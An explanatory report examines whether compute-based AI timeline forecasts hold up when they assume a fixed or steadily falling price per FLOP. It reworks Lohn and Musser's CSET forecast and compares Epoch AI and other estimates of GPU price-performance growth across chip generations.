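# Whether AI forecasts that assume constant cost per unit of compute hold up as hardware changes

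## How a forecast turns spending on compute into a date

AI forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. Many of the best-known forecasts are based on compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Forecasters use compute because they can measure it and because models trained with more of it have generally performed better. They estimate how much money developers will spend, how much compute that money will buy, and how capable the resulting models will be, then use these estimates to work out the year when AI will reach the given level.

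To convert spending into compute, forecasters need a price per unit of compute, which changes as chips change. Some hold that price constant, while others assume it falls at a constant rate. Nearly all of them treat a unit of compute as the same on every chip.

### The units

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is its FLOP/s, the number of operations it performs each second. A FLOP is an amount of work and FLOP/s is a rate, like kilometres and kilometres per hour.

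Training fits a model to its data, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used in the process. The largest known training run in the records of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI trends, is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Running a finished model to produce answers, called inference, also uses compute, but the forecasts that matter most here estimate the cost of the training run.

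Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number in a calculation. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the operations a chip performs per second, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Real jobs also run well below the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. The share of peak speed that a job achieves, called utilisation, is typically 30–50% in large training runs.

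Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, shows how these quantities fit together. The developers of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, reported roughly 2,500 days of work on the V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 0.3 gives 8.1×10^21 FLOP for the run. Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly when developers publish enough about a model's design and data, which avoids guessing the utilisation.

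### From dollars to FLOP

The conversion itself is an identity:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

It holds by definition, so all the risk lies in what the forecaster puts into it. The last term, FLOP per dollar, is also called price-performance. For a developer who rents chips by the hour it breaks down further:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ price of one chip for one hour

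Training ImageGPT took 2,500 chip-days, or 60,000 chip-hours. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) gives a Google Cloud price of $2.48 an hour for a V100. At that price, the run would have cost about $149,000, or one dollar for every 5.4×10^16 FLOP. A faster chip, higher utilization or a lower hourly price would each have increased the FLOP per dollar.

Forecasters multiply the yearly growth in spending by the yearly growth in compute per dollar to get the growth in training compute. If spending grows 3× a year and each dollar buys 1.5× as much compute as the year before, training compute grows 4.5× a year. Growth rates are easier to compare as doublings per year, because doublings add. A quantity that grows 4× a year doubles twice a year, while one that grows 1.41× a year doubles once every two years.

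Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5× a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives growth in compute per dollar of about 1.43× a year. Measured in doublings, training compute grows by 2.32 a year. Higher spending accounts for 1.81 of these and compute per dollar for the other 0.51, or one doubling roughly every two years. On these figures, nearly four-fifths of the growth in training compute has come from spending more money.

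The 1.43 comes from dividing the growth of training compute by the growth of cost, so errors in either estimate affect it. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for the growth of training compute. With cost growth held at 3.5×, that interval alone puts the result anywhere from 1.14× to 1.71×.

Individual models provide a rough check. Epoch AI lists GPT-3, from May 2020, at 3.1×10^23 FLOP and $2 million, and Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5×10^26 FLOP and $500 million. FLOP per dollar therefore rose about 6.5-fold in a little over five years, or 1.44× a year. This is very close to 1.43×, but the data are too imprecise to support so close a match. Most of the listed costs are given to one significant figure, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, comes to 1.7×10^18 FLOP per dollar, well above Grok 4's 1.0×10^18 a year and a half later.

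### Why the chip figure differs

Epoch AI also measures chips on their own, and estimates that performance per average dollar of AI chip spending has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. This is close to the first figure, but the two cover different things and could easily have been further apart.

The training figures start in 2020, while the chip series runs from the beginning of 2023 to the end of 2025. They also measure different costs. The chip series uses only the purchase price of the chip or module. In its estimates of training cost, Epoch AI has spread the cost of the whole cluster over the training period, and only about half of the total goes on the main chips. If networking equipment or electricity gets cheaper more slowly than chips do, compute per dollar of training cost rises more slowly than compute per dollar spent on chips.

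Rising utilisation would have the opposite effect, because the chip series uses peak speeds from specification sheets and so leaves out any gain from keeping chips busier. In a breakdown of training compute, Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with usable estimates. The sample is small and the interval runs from no growth to 1.2×, but a real gain of 1.1× a year would raise the 1.49× figure to about 1.64×.

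The chip series and Epoch AI's training figures also treat precision differently. The chip series multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that doubles its speed by halving its bits therefore scores no higher. Epoch AI's training figures count every operation as one FLOP regardless of precision, so a developer who moves a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit operations can appear to get twice the compute for the same money.

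The length of training runs also grew, by 1.53× a year from 2018 in the same breakdown by Epoch AI. Whether this counts toward price-performance depends on how the forecaster calculates the cost of a run. If the forecaster charges a run for the chip-hours it uses, a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much, and FLOP per dollar stays the same. If the forecaster counts the money spent on buying the chips, a longer run gets more FLOP for the same money. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay that revisits two well-known forecasts, lists run length as a separate factor beside spending and price, and notes that both forecasts left it out. A forecaster who combines a purchase budget with a rental-style price can leave out a factor about as large as the whole improvement in price-performance.

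### From FLOP to a year

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters account for this by using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year.

An interactive model that Epoch AI published in 2023 shows each step from spending to a date. It starts with estimates of $61 million for the largest training run of 2023 and 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar for price-performance, which give about 2.4×10^25 physical FLOP. It projects spending and price-performance forward, multiplies them together and by a projected gain from algorithms, and compares the result with an estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The forecast date is the first year in which the result exceeds that requirement. Because every input is uncertain,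 the model repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The median date was 2029.

The price of compute is one of several factors in such a forecast, and lately not the largest. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute at 5× a year and cites a range of 2–6× for algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines hardware, investment and algorithms into a conservative estimate that effective compute grows about 10× a year. If price-performance contributes 1.43× of that 10×, it accounts for roughly a sixth of the doublings in effective compute. An error in the price assumption can therefore shift a near-term date, but it would not be the main factor determining that date as long as spending and algorithmic efficiency keep growing at their current rates.

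### Three meanings of "constant cost"

A forecaster who says that the cost of compute is constant may mean any of three things.

1. **Fixed price.** A FLOP costs the same in every future year. This is the simplest choice for a budget projection, where the aim is to see how soon a trend in compute would exhaust the available money. Lohn and Musser begin with it and relax it later.
2. **Fixed rate.** Price-performance improves by the same percentage every year. Long-range forecasts tend to work this way. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimates the compute needed for transformative AI by comparison with the brain and with evolution, Ajeya Cotra has the price of compute halve about every 2.5 years, as Epoch AI summarises it. That is an improvement of 1.32× a year. She also has it level off after a total gain of a million-fold, so her rate is constant only for the earlier part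 of the forecast.
3. **Common unit.** A FLOP is worth the same on every chip and for every task. Almost every forecast based on compute relies on this, including the ones that disagree about price, because the assumption is already in the data.

The common-unit assumption is easy to miss because it looks like a measuring convention. Epoch AI states that it applies no multiplier for operations that may be more valuable in one number format than in another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends the same practice to developers, on the grounds that the total number of operations is the main driver of capability. This rule is reasonable for deciding whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold, since it gives different companies comparable answers, but it is less safe for forecasting prices. If developers halve the precision of their training runs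 and operations per dollar double, a forecaster who extends that doubling assumes that precision can keep halving.

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) distinguishes "logical compute", the operations that training a model requires, from the time, power and hardware needed to carry them out. The paper warns that if logical compute is not tied to those physical resources, a redefinition of compute can hide engineering gains.

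### Two questions with opposite answers

Based on the chip data, assuming a fixed price per unit of compute is clearly wrong for 2023 to 2025. The direction of the resulting forecast error depends on the question the forecaster asked.

Forecasters can estimate when compute will become unaffordable or when a required amount will become affordable. For the first estimate, they assume a growth rate for training compute, calculate its cost, and find the year when that cost passes some limit, such as a share of national income. For the second, they assume a growth rate for spending, calculate how much compute the money will buy, and find the year when the total reaches the required amount.

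Epoch AI's growth rates show the contrast. Suppose the spending limit is 1,000 times the cost of today's largest training run, and the forecast requires 1,000 times the compute that run used.

| Question | What the forecaster extends | Date if price stays fixed | Date if FLOP per dollar grows 1.43× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does compute become unaffordable? | Compute, at 5× a year | 4.3 years | 5.5 years |
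| When does the required compute become affordable? | Spending, at 3.5× a year | 5.5 years | 4.3 years |

If compute grows 5× a year and its price is fixed, spending on it also grows 5× a year. If the price falls, spending grows only 3.5× a year and reaches the budget limit 1.2 years later. If instead spending is what grows 3.5× a year, a fixed price means that compute also grows 3.5× a year. A falling price raises that to 5×, so the required amount of compute becomes affordable 1.2 years sooner. A forecaster who wrongly assumes a fixed price will therefore set the date of the budget limit too early and the date of the required compute too late.

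Cotra asked the affordability question, as did Epoch AI in its interactive model, though both also capped spending. Carey asked an early version of the unaffordability question in a 2018 calculation described in *Transformative AI and Compute*. He assumed that nobody would spend more than 1% of US GDP on a project, and estimated that the compute trend would hit that limit in 3.5 to 10 years. Lohn and Musser asked when the largest training run would cost more than US GDP. Their answer was June 2026 with a fixed price for compute, and May 2027 with compute per dollar doubling every two years.

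## A forecast that held the price of compute fixed

Lohn and Musser wrote their forecast for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They estimated how long developers could keep adding compute to their largest training runs at the pace of the 2010s. Assuming a fixed price of compute instead of a falling one changed their estimated end date by less than a year, because the trend they were extending was very steep. On the slower trend that followed, the same assumption shifts the date by years.

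### From OpenAI's trend to June 2026

The trend came from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), a blog post that shares its title with the CSET report. OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Like Epoch AI, it counted operations directly where a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise worked from chip-time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. It aimed to get each estimate within a factor of two or three, which was precise enough because compute had grown more than 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings at one every 3.4 months.

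OpenAI attributed some of the growth to better chips, but most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most of the systems ran on one to eight GPUs, the graphics processors that most developers use for training. From 2014 to 2016, the large systems ran on 10 to 100.

Lohn and Musser measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 FLOP/s sustained for a day, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP. They priced it on the TPU v3, a Google AI chip that developers could rent through Google Cloud. At the chip's advertised peak speed, a petaFLOPS-day took about 57 hours and cost about $450, or 1.9×10^17 FLOP per dollar. The V100 price used earlier for ImageGPT gives 1.8×10^17 FLOP per dollar at full speed, so the choice of chip made little difference to the price.

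GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days to train, or roughly $1.65 million at this price. According to the trend, the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release should have used 20,000 petaFLOPS-days. By the end of 2021 the trend had reached just over a million petaFLOPS-days, or about $450 million, but nobody had paid for such a run. The projected cost then passed that of the National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) in October 2022 and that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023. In October 2024 it passed $450 billion, the modern equivalent of a year of the Apollo programme.

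The headline date takes only a few more steps to reproduce:

1. US GDP in 2021 was $23.3 trillion, about 52,000 times $450 million.
2. Multiplying by 52,000 takes about 15.7 doublings.
3. At 3.4 months per doubling, that takes about 53 months.
4. Counting 53 months from the end of 2021 gives June 2026.

Lohn and Musser used the date when a model would cost a year of US GDP as an outer limit, since they did not expect anyone to spend that much. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years if it had not broken already.

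Large errors in the starting cost hardly affect this date. The $450 figure assumes that chips run at full speed all the time, which they never do, and Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million, 2.8 times their own figure, was a more accurate cost for GPT-3. Raising every cost by the same factor removes 1.5 doublings from the gap and brings the date forward by only five months.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, considered a sudden hardware breakthrough that makes compute 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the usual improvement. Using nearly the same trend, he found that even this would postpone the limit by only three to four years.

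### Why a falling price barely moved the date

Lohn and Musser then let the price of compute fall. They found that the cost of the largest run would pass US GDP in November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two. They added in a note that even if it doubled every year, this would happen before the end of the decade.

A short derivation shows why. Let compute grow by *g* doublings a year and price-performance by *p* doublings a year. Cost is compute divided by compute per dollar, so it grows by *g* − *p* doublings a year. If the starting cost is *D* doublings below the limit, then:

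wait with a fixed price = D ÷ g

wait with a falling price = D ÷ (g − p)

Dividing the second expression by the first gives g ÷ (g − p), which equals 1 + p ÷ (g − p). A falling price therefore lengthens the wait by the fraction p ÷ (g − p), whatever the size of the gap.

A doubling every 3.4 months is 3.53 doublings a year. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, *p* is 0.5 and the fraction is 0.5 ÷ (3.53 − 0.5), or about 17%. Adding 17% to 53 months gives March 2027. If compute per dollar doubles every four years, the formula gives October 2026. Both dates are slightly earlier than Lohn and Musser's, partly because Lohn and Musser assume GDP grows by 3% a year, while the formula holds it constant.

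The result depends on how fast compute grows compared with price-performance. The table applies several pairs of growth rates to the same gap of 15.7 doublings. These rates include Epoch AI's current figures of 5× a year for training compute (a doubling every 5.2 months) and 1.49× a year for price-performance.

| Growth of compute | Growth of compute per dollar | Wait if price is fixed | Wait if price falls | Increase |
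|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.4 months | Doubles every 4 years | 4.4 years | 4.8 years | 8% |
| Doubles every 3.4 months | Doubles every 2 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years | 17% |
| Doubles every 3.4 months | 1.49× a year | 4.4 years | 5.3 years | 19% |
| Doubles every 3.4 months | Doubles every year | 4.4 years | 6.2 years | 40% |
| 5× a year | 1.49× a year | 6.8 years | 9.0 years | 33% |
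| 2× a year | 1.49× a year | 15.7 years | 37.0 years | 135% |

If price-performance grows 1.49× a year, the falling price of compute lets OpenAI's trend continue about ten months longer and the current trend more than two years longer. If compute use only doubled each year, that trend could continue more than two decades longer. Lohn and Musser presented their result as robust to the price of compute, which was true for a trend as fast as OpenAI's, but the same test on a slower trend would have shown that the price matters a great deal.

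The rerun is close to a real forecast, because Grok 4 cost about $500 million in July 2025, close to the $450 million starting point. Counting from Grok 4, the largest run would cost more than the 2021 US GDP in early 2032 if the price of compute stayed fixed, or in mid-2034 if it fell. As in the original, these dates are outer limits, and the trend would have to slow well before them.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), published a year after the CSET report, used a slower trend. It projected that the largest training run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in 2032. The projection started from Minerva, a Google model from June 2022 with an estimated hardware cost of $3.27 million, and extended the past growth in cost of about 3.1× a year. Training compute in the paper's data was growing about 5× a year, so at a fixed price per unit of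 compute, the cost would also have grown about 5× a year and reached $233 billion in 2029.

### The evidence for flat prices

Lohn and Musser had some reason to hold the price of compute fixed. They compared archived copies of cloud providers' web pages and found that Amazon's GPU prices had not changed since at least 2017, nor Google's since at least 2019. The only exception was the T4, a chip that developers rarely use to train large models. But an unchanged price for an old chip is weak evidence that the price of compute is fixed, because developers can switch to newer chips that do more for each dollar.

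Their comparison of two chip generations is more useful. On Google Cloud, Nvidia's A100 from 2020 cost $2.939 an hour and performed 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations a second. The V100 from 2017 cost $2.48 an hour and performed 14 to 16.4 trillion. They estimate that the A100 performed 5% more operations per dollar, but the gain ranges from almost nothing to 18% depending on which V100 speed one uses.

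This result depends on counting 32-bit operations. GPT-3 used 16-bit numbers, and Lohn and Musser noted that lower precision let Nvidia's newest chips train two to three times faster than those of 2017. At the same hourly prices, that speedup gives 1.7 to 2.5 times as much training per dollar. OpenAI's trend counts each operation once regardless of precision, so the price of compute had been falling in the trend's own unit. Lohn and Musser gave these gains little weight because they thought developers would soon reach the practical limits of lower precision.

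For the longer history, they cited estimates that compute per dollar had doubled every 2.3 years since the 1940s, slowing to every three to five years in the 2010s, which is where their four-year case came from. They considered much of the underlying data outdated or dubious, but argued that this did not matter because the date hardly changed.

They also warned that the price of compute might rise if demand outgrew supply. In 2021, shortages had already pushed GPU prices to two or three times retail. A one-off doubling of the price would have brought their forecast date forward by only 3.4 months, so a rise would have affected the forecast as little as a fall. Their warning was still a good one about the market, since rents for AI chips did rise in 2026.

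### What happened by June 2026

By the end of June 2026, no training run had cost anything close to US GDP. If OpenAI's trend had continued, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 5.5 billion petaFLOPS-days. Grok 4 used about 5.8 million, roughly a thousandth as much.

Lohn and Musser were therefore right to predict that the trend would break and to suspect that it already had. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date. Nvidia researchers had estimated that a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, would need 42,000 petaFLOPS-days, or about $19 million at the TPU price. Even if someone had released such a model in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend.

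These were small sums for large technology companies, so the trend broke long before developers reached the limit of what they could pay. The difficulty of using more chips in parallel is a more plausible cause. Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from 2021, was so large that its developers had to spread each copy over 280 GPUs. Lohn and Musser called data traffic between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

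They were less successful in predicting what would come next. They expected growth in compute to slow, and progress to depend far more on better algorithms and hardware and on models built for particular applications. They saw a possible sign of this at OpenAI, which was adapting GPT-3 into products such as Codex, its programming model, while GPT-4 was slow to arrive.

Lohn's *Scaling AI* (2023) found further support for this view. He took models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, and fitted both a straight line and a bent line to their compute over time. The bent line, which showed a slowdown, fitted far better. The gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had also grown, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Returns to spending looked poor too. On one set of programming problems, he estimated that a $10 million model would succeed 64% of the time, a $100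 million model 74%, and a trillion-dollar model only 91%. He concluded that companies seemed more reluctant to increase their spending.

Growth in training compute did slow, but it did not keep slowing. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. An increase that large takes nearly six years at 5× a year, but would have taken under four on OpenAI's trend.

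Other forecasters also expected spending to level off. The Epoch AI study of training costs included a simple extrapolation, but its best guess was that the cost of the largest run would grow only 1.6× a year from 2025, and it cited the CSET report in support. Epoch AI now reports growth of 3.5× a year, which is closer to the simple extrapolation.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023, as Josh You of Epoch AI notes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion. Anthropic's $40 billion, which covers all its training, experiments and service to customers, is less than 0.2% of US GDP. The CSET projection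 put the cost of a single training run at more than 500 times that amount.

The comparison is less lopsided for the industry as a whole. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected AI capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, more than the $450 billion that Lohn and Musser gave for a year of Apollo. But that spending covers many companies' data centres and power contracts as well as chips.

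Developers can spend this much partly because they do not have to pay upfront. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was under $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover part of the losses if Anthropic defaults. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term.

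Borrowing still depends on revenue that can repay it. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second, Dina reports. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's spending commitments had reached about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. By the CSET report's method, Anthropic's spending on compute would pass the US GDP of 2021 in the spring of 2031 if it kept growing 4× a year from $40 billion. The current growth in spending therefore cannot last either, and this calculation doesn't assume a price for compute because it starts from dollars.

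### The chip-supply estimate

Lohn and Musser also asked whether there would be enough chips. Manufacturers shipped 123 million GPUs in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia's share of about 15% implied roughly 75 million a year. Data centres brought in 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assigned 37% of its chips to data centres, or about 28 million. Nvidia had about 80% of the data-centre market, which implied about 35 million data-centre chips a year from all manufacturers.

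The forecast assumed that each chip lasts three years and sustains 163 trillion FLOP/s, a speed researchers had measured on A100s. The 105 million chips sold in three years could then perform about 19 billion petaFLOPS-days over their lifetimes. OpenAI's trend reaches that total around December 2025. A single model would by then need every AI chip in every data centre for three years, so on this estimate chips would run out before money.

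The number of chips was much too high, as Lohn and Musser suspected. Data-centre chips cost far more than gaming chips, so 37% of revenue came from a much smaller share of units. Even after five years of rapid growth in the industry, Broadcom, one of the main suppliers, shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about 3 million a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

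Faster chips made up for part of this error. Epoch AI estimates that by the third quarter of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equal in computing power to about 16 million H100s. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 30–50% utilisation, these chips would deliver between a quarter and a half of the speed that Lohn and Musser assumed for the end of 2025. On OpenAI's trend, this shortfall would have brought the date forward by about four to six months.

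The forecast also held yearly chip supply constant, which is a more serious problem. The total computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growing supply delays a chip shortage just as falling prices delay the point when money runs out, and both effects matter more when training compute grows slowly.

The supply of chips could still limit training runs. At 40% utilisation, the AI chips sold by the third quarter of 2025 could perform about 2×10^29 FLOP in a year, and Grok 4's training run used the equivalent of about 0.25% of that. Epoch AI reports that total computing capacity recently grew 2.6× in a year. If that continued while the largest run grew 5× a year, a single run would need a full year's output from the world's AI chips by about 2034. The cost of the largest run would pass US GDP at around the same time, assuming compute prices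 keep falling.

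## How fast computation per dollar has improved across chip generations

The price of compute has kept falling since Lohn and Musser wrote their forecast, but researchers who track chip prices disagree about how fast. Their estimates of the yearly improvement in computation per dollar range from 26%, which doubles it in three years, to 69%, which doubles it in 16 months. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers measured, so a forecaster who uses one of these rates needs to know how it was calculated.

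### Estimates from list prices

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI merged two datasets covering 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. They divided each chip's 32-bit speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is growth of about 33% a year. Earlier estimates of the doubling time for GPUs ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

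Machine-learning researchers commonly used only 26 of the 470 GPUs. For those 26, computation per dollar doubled every 2.07 years (40% a year), though with so few chips the interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that the faster rate partly reflected laboratories moving to better GPUs over time. When they kept only the best-value GPU of each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years (26% a year). They settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years, as Cotra had assumed.

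Counting 32-bit operations was already a poor way to compare AI chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives nearly the same doubling times, but warns that 32-bit figures can be misleading about which chip is best. By that measure, the best value was a consumer graphics card from AMD, the Radeon RX 7900 XTX. For 4-bit operations, Nvidia's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as many per dollar. Our World in Data's public data series *GPU computational performance per dollar* still uses the 32-bit measure, but notes that modern training usually runs faster at lower precision.

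Epoch AI's next estimate covered leading data-centre hardware. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reports that price-performance grew by about 30% a year, a rate at which it doubles every 2.6 years. Epoch AI took the release price of a complete Nvidia server with eight GPUs, divided it by eight and adjusted for inflation, rather than using the price of the bare chip.

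Other researchers have read that 30% in two ways. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses it as a 1.3× yearly gain in performance per dollar, which matches the title of Rahman's work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a 30% yearly fall in cost, which means a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much compute as the year before. Over ten years, the first reading gives a 14-fold gain and the second 35-fold.

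### What the average dollar has bought since 2023

A list of chips treats a model that sold in the millions and one that hardly sold at all as equals. Epoch AI avoids this in its current estimate by weighting chips by their sales. For each quarter since the start of 2023, it calculates:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Performance means the bit-adjusted speed described earlier, called Total Processing Performance in US export rules. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, and both come to 1.58×10^16 bit-operations per second.

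Prices are harder to determine because most of these chips have no single list price. Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid from reported transactions, executives' statements and order values, and usually uses the same price for a chip in every year. The exception is the H100, which it combines with the similar H200 and prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, it uses what the companies spend to procure them, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

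The chips bought in the last quarter of 2025 offered an average of 2.32 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, weighted by spending. Of the $60.1 billion total, buyers spent $32.0 billion on Nvidia's GB300, which offered 2.33 times, and $15.5 billion on the GB200, which offered 1.76 times. Google's TPU v6e offered 5.88 times but accounted for less than 3% of spending, so it hardly moved the average.

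After adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought 5.6×10^11 bit-operations per second at the beginning of 2023 and 1.4×10^12 at the end of 2025. An exponential trend fitted to those twelve quarters rises 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means doubling every 1.7 years.

### Progress comes in steps

Performance per dollar grew at close to the 49% rate in almost no individual quarter. According to Epoch AI, it grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. The quarterly averages below come from Epoch AI's figures for spending and performance per dollar.

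| Quarter | GB200 and GB300 share of spending | Average performance per dollar (H100 at 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024 Q2 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q3 | 0% | 1.03 |
| 2024 Q4 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 79% | 2.32 |

The improvement also varies from one generation to the next. When Nvidia's H100 was replacing the A100 in early 2023, it offered 1.27 times as much performance per dollar. When the GB200 began replacing the H100 in late 2024, it offered 1.91 times as much. Nvidia introduced these generations two years apart, so the first improvement averages about 13% a year and the second about 38%.

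Export controls caused part of the flat stretch. In 2024 Nvidia was selling the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with US rules on exports to China. It had about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for around a tenth of all spending for most of that year, but it had disappeared from the figures by the end of 2025. Without the H20, growth doubles to 14% a year in the flat stretch and falls to 82% in the steep one, so the step is smaller but still there.

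The table shows how much the choice of quarters affects a forecast. It takes trends fitted to the first six quarters, the last six, and all twelve, and extends each by five years. It also applies each rate to the earlier example of a forecast that requires 1,000 times today's compute, with spending growing 3.5× a year.

| Quarters fitted | Growth in performance per dollar | Gain after five years | Wait for 1,000 times the compute |
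|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 to 2024 Q2 | 7% a year | 1.4× | 5.2 years |
| 2024 Q3 to 2025 Q4 | 97% a year | 30× | 3.6 years |
| All twelve | 49% a year | 7.3× | 4.2 years |

The two shorter fits differ 21-fold in how much computation a dollar buys after five years. Their forecast dates differ by only 1.6 years because most of the growth in compute comes from rising spending. If spending stalled, the choice of which quarters to fit would matter far more.

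Neither short fit falls inside Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66%. That interval comes from refitting the trend to random resamples of the data, so it measures how well one line describes these twelve quarters, not how large the next generation's gain will be. The series contains only one complete changeover, from the H100's generation to Blackwell, which is too few for any statistical method to give a reliable range for future changeovers.

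By the end of 2025 this changeover was nearly finished. The average dollar bought about as much performance as a dollar spent on the GB300, and average performance per dollar rose only 2.5% in the last quarter. Another large rise would require a new generation of chips or a shift in spending towards cheaper ones such as Google's. Epoch AI still listed growth of 1.49× a year on its dashboard in November 2026, but its sales estimates for 2026 were incomplete, so that figure doesn't reflect any plateau or new jump that year.

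### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

A longer series helps to put this single step in context. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They left out gaming cards and other makers' chips, on the grounds that most AI developers use Nvidia's data-centre line. They then fitted an exponential trend to each specification:

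| Specification | Growth a year, all 102 GPUs | Growth a year, fastest GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 69% |
| Memory size | 23% | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 30% |
| Release price | 15% | 23% |
| Power | 5% | 9% |

Chip speed has grown by a factor of 1.62 a year and price by a factor of 1.15, so speed per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.41. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit the ratio directly and get the same result for 16-bit performance per dollar, which grew 41% a year, while 32-bit performance per dollar grew 31%. Performance per dollar grew slightly more slowly for the fastest GPU of each year than for the whole line, because buyers pay a premium for the top model.

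Memory per dollar grew only 9% a year, and memory bandwidth per dollar 8%, so a job that spends its time waiting for data gained much less than these speeds suggest.

The price data are the weakest part of the study. Nvidia usually doesn't announce official prices for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of the GPUs from their per-dollar analysis because they had no reliable price for them, and they describe the release price as a somewhat theoretical notion.

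### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Chips | Speed | Price | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | Per GPU | 33% |
| Rahman | Leading data-centre GPUs | Peak | One-eighth of a server, adjusted for inflation | 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia GPUs with known prices, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | Release price, not adjusted for inflation | 41% |
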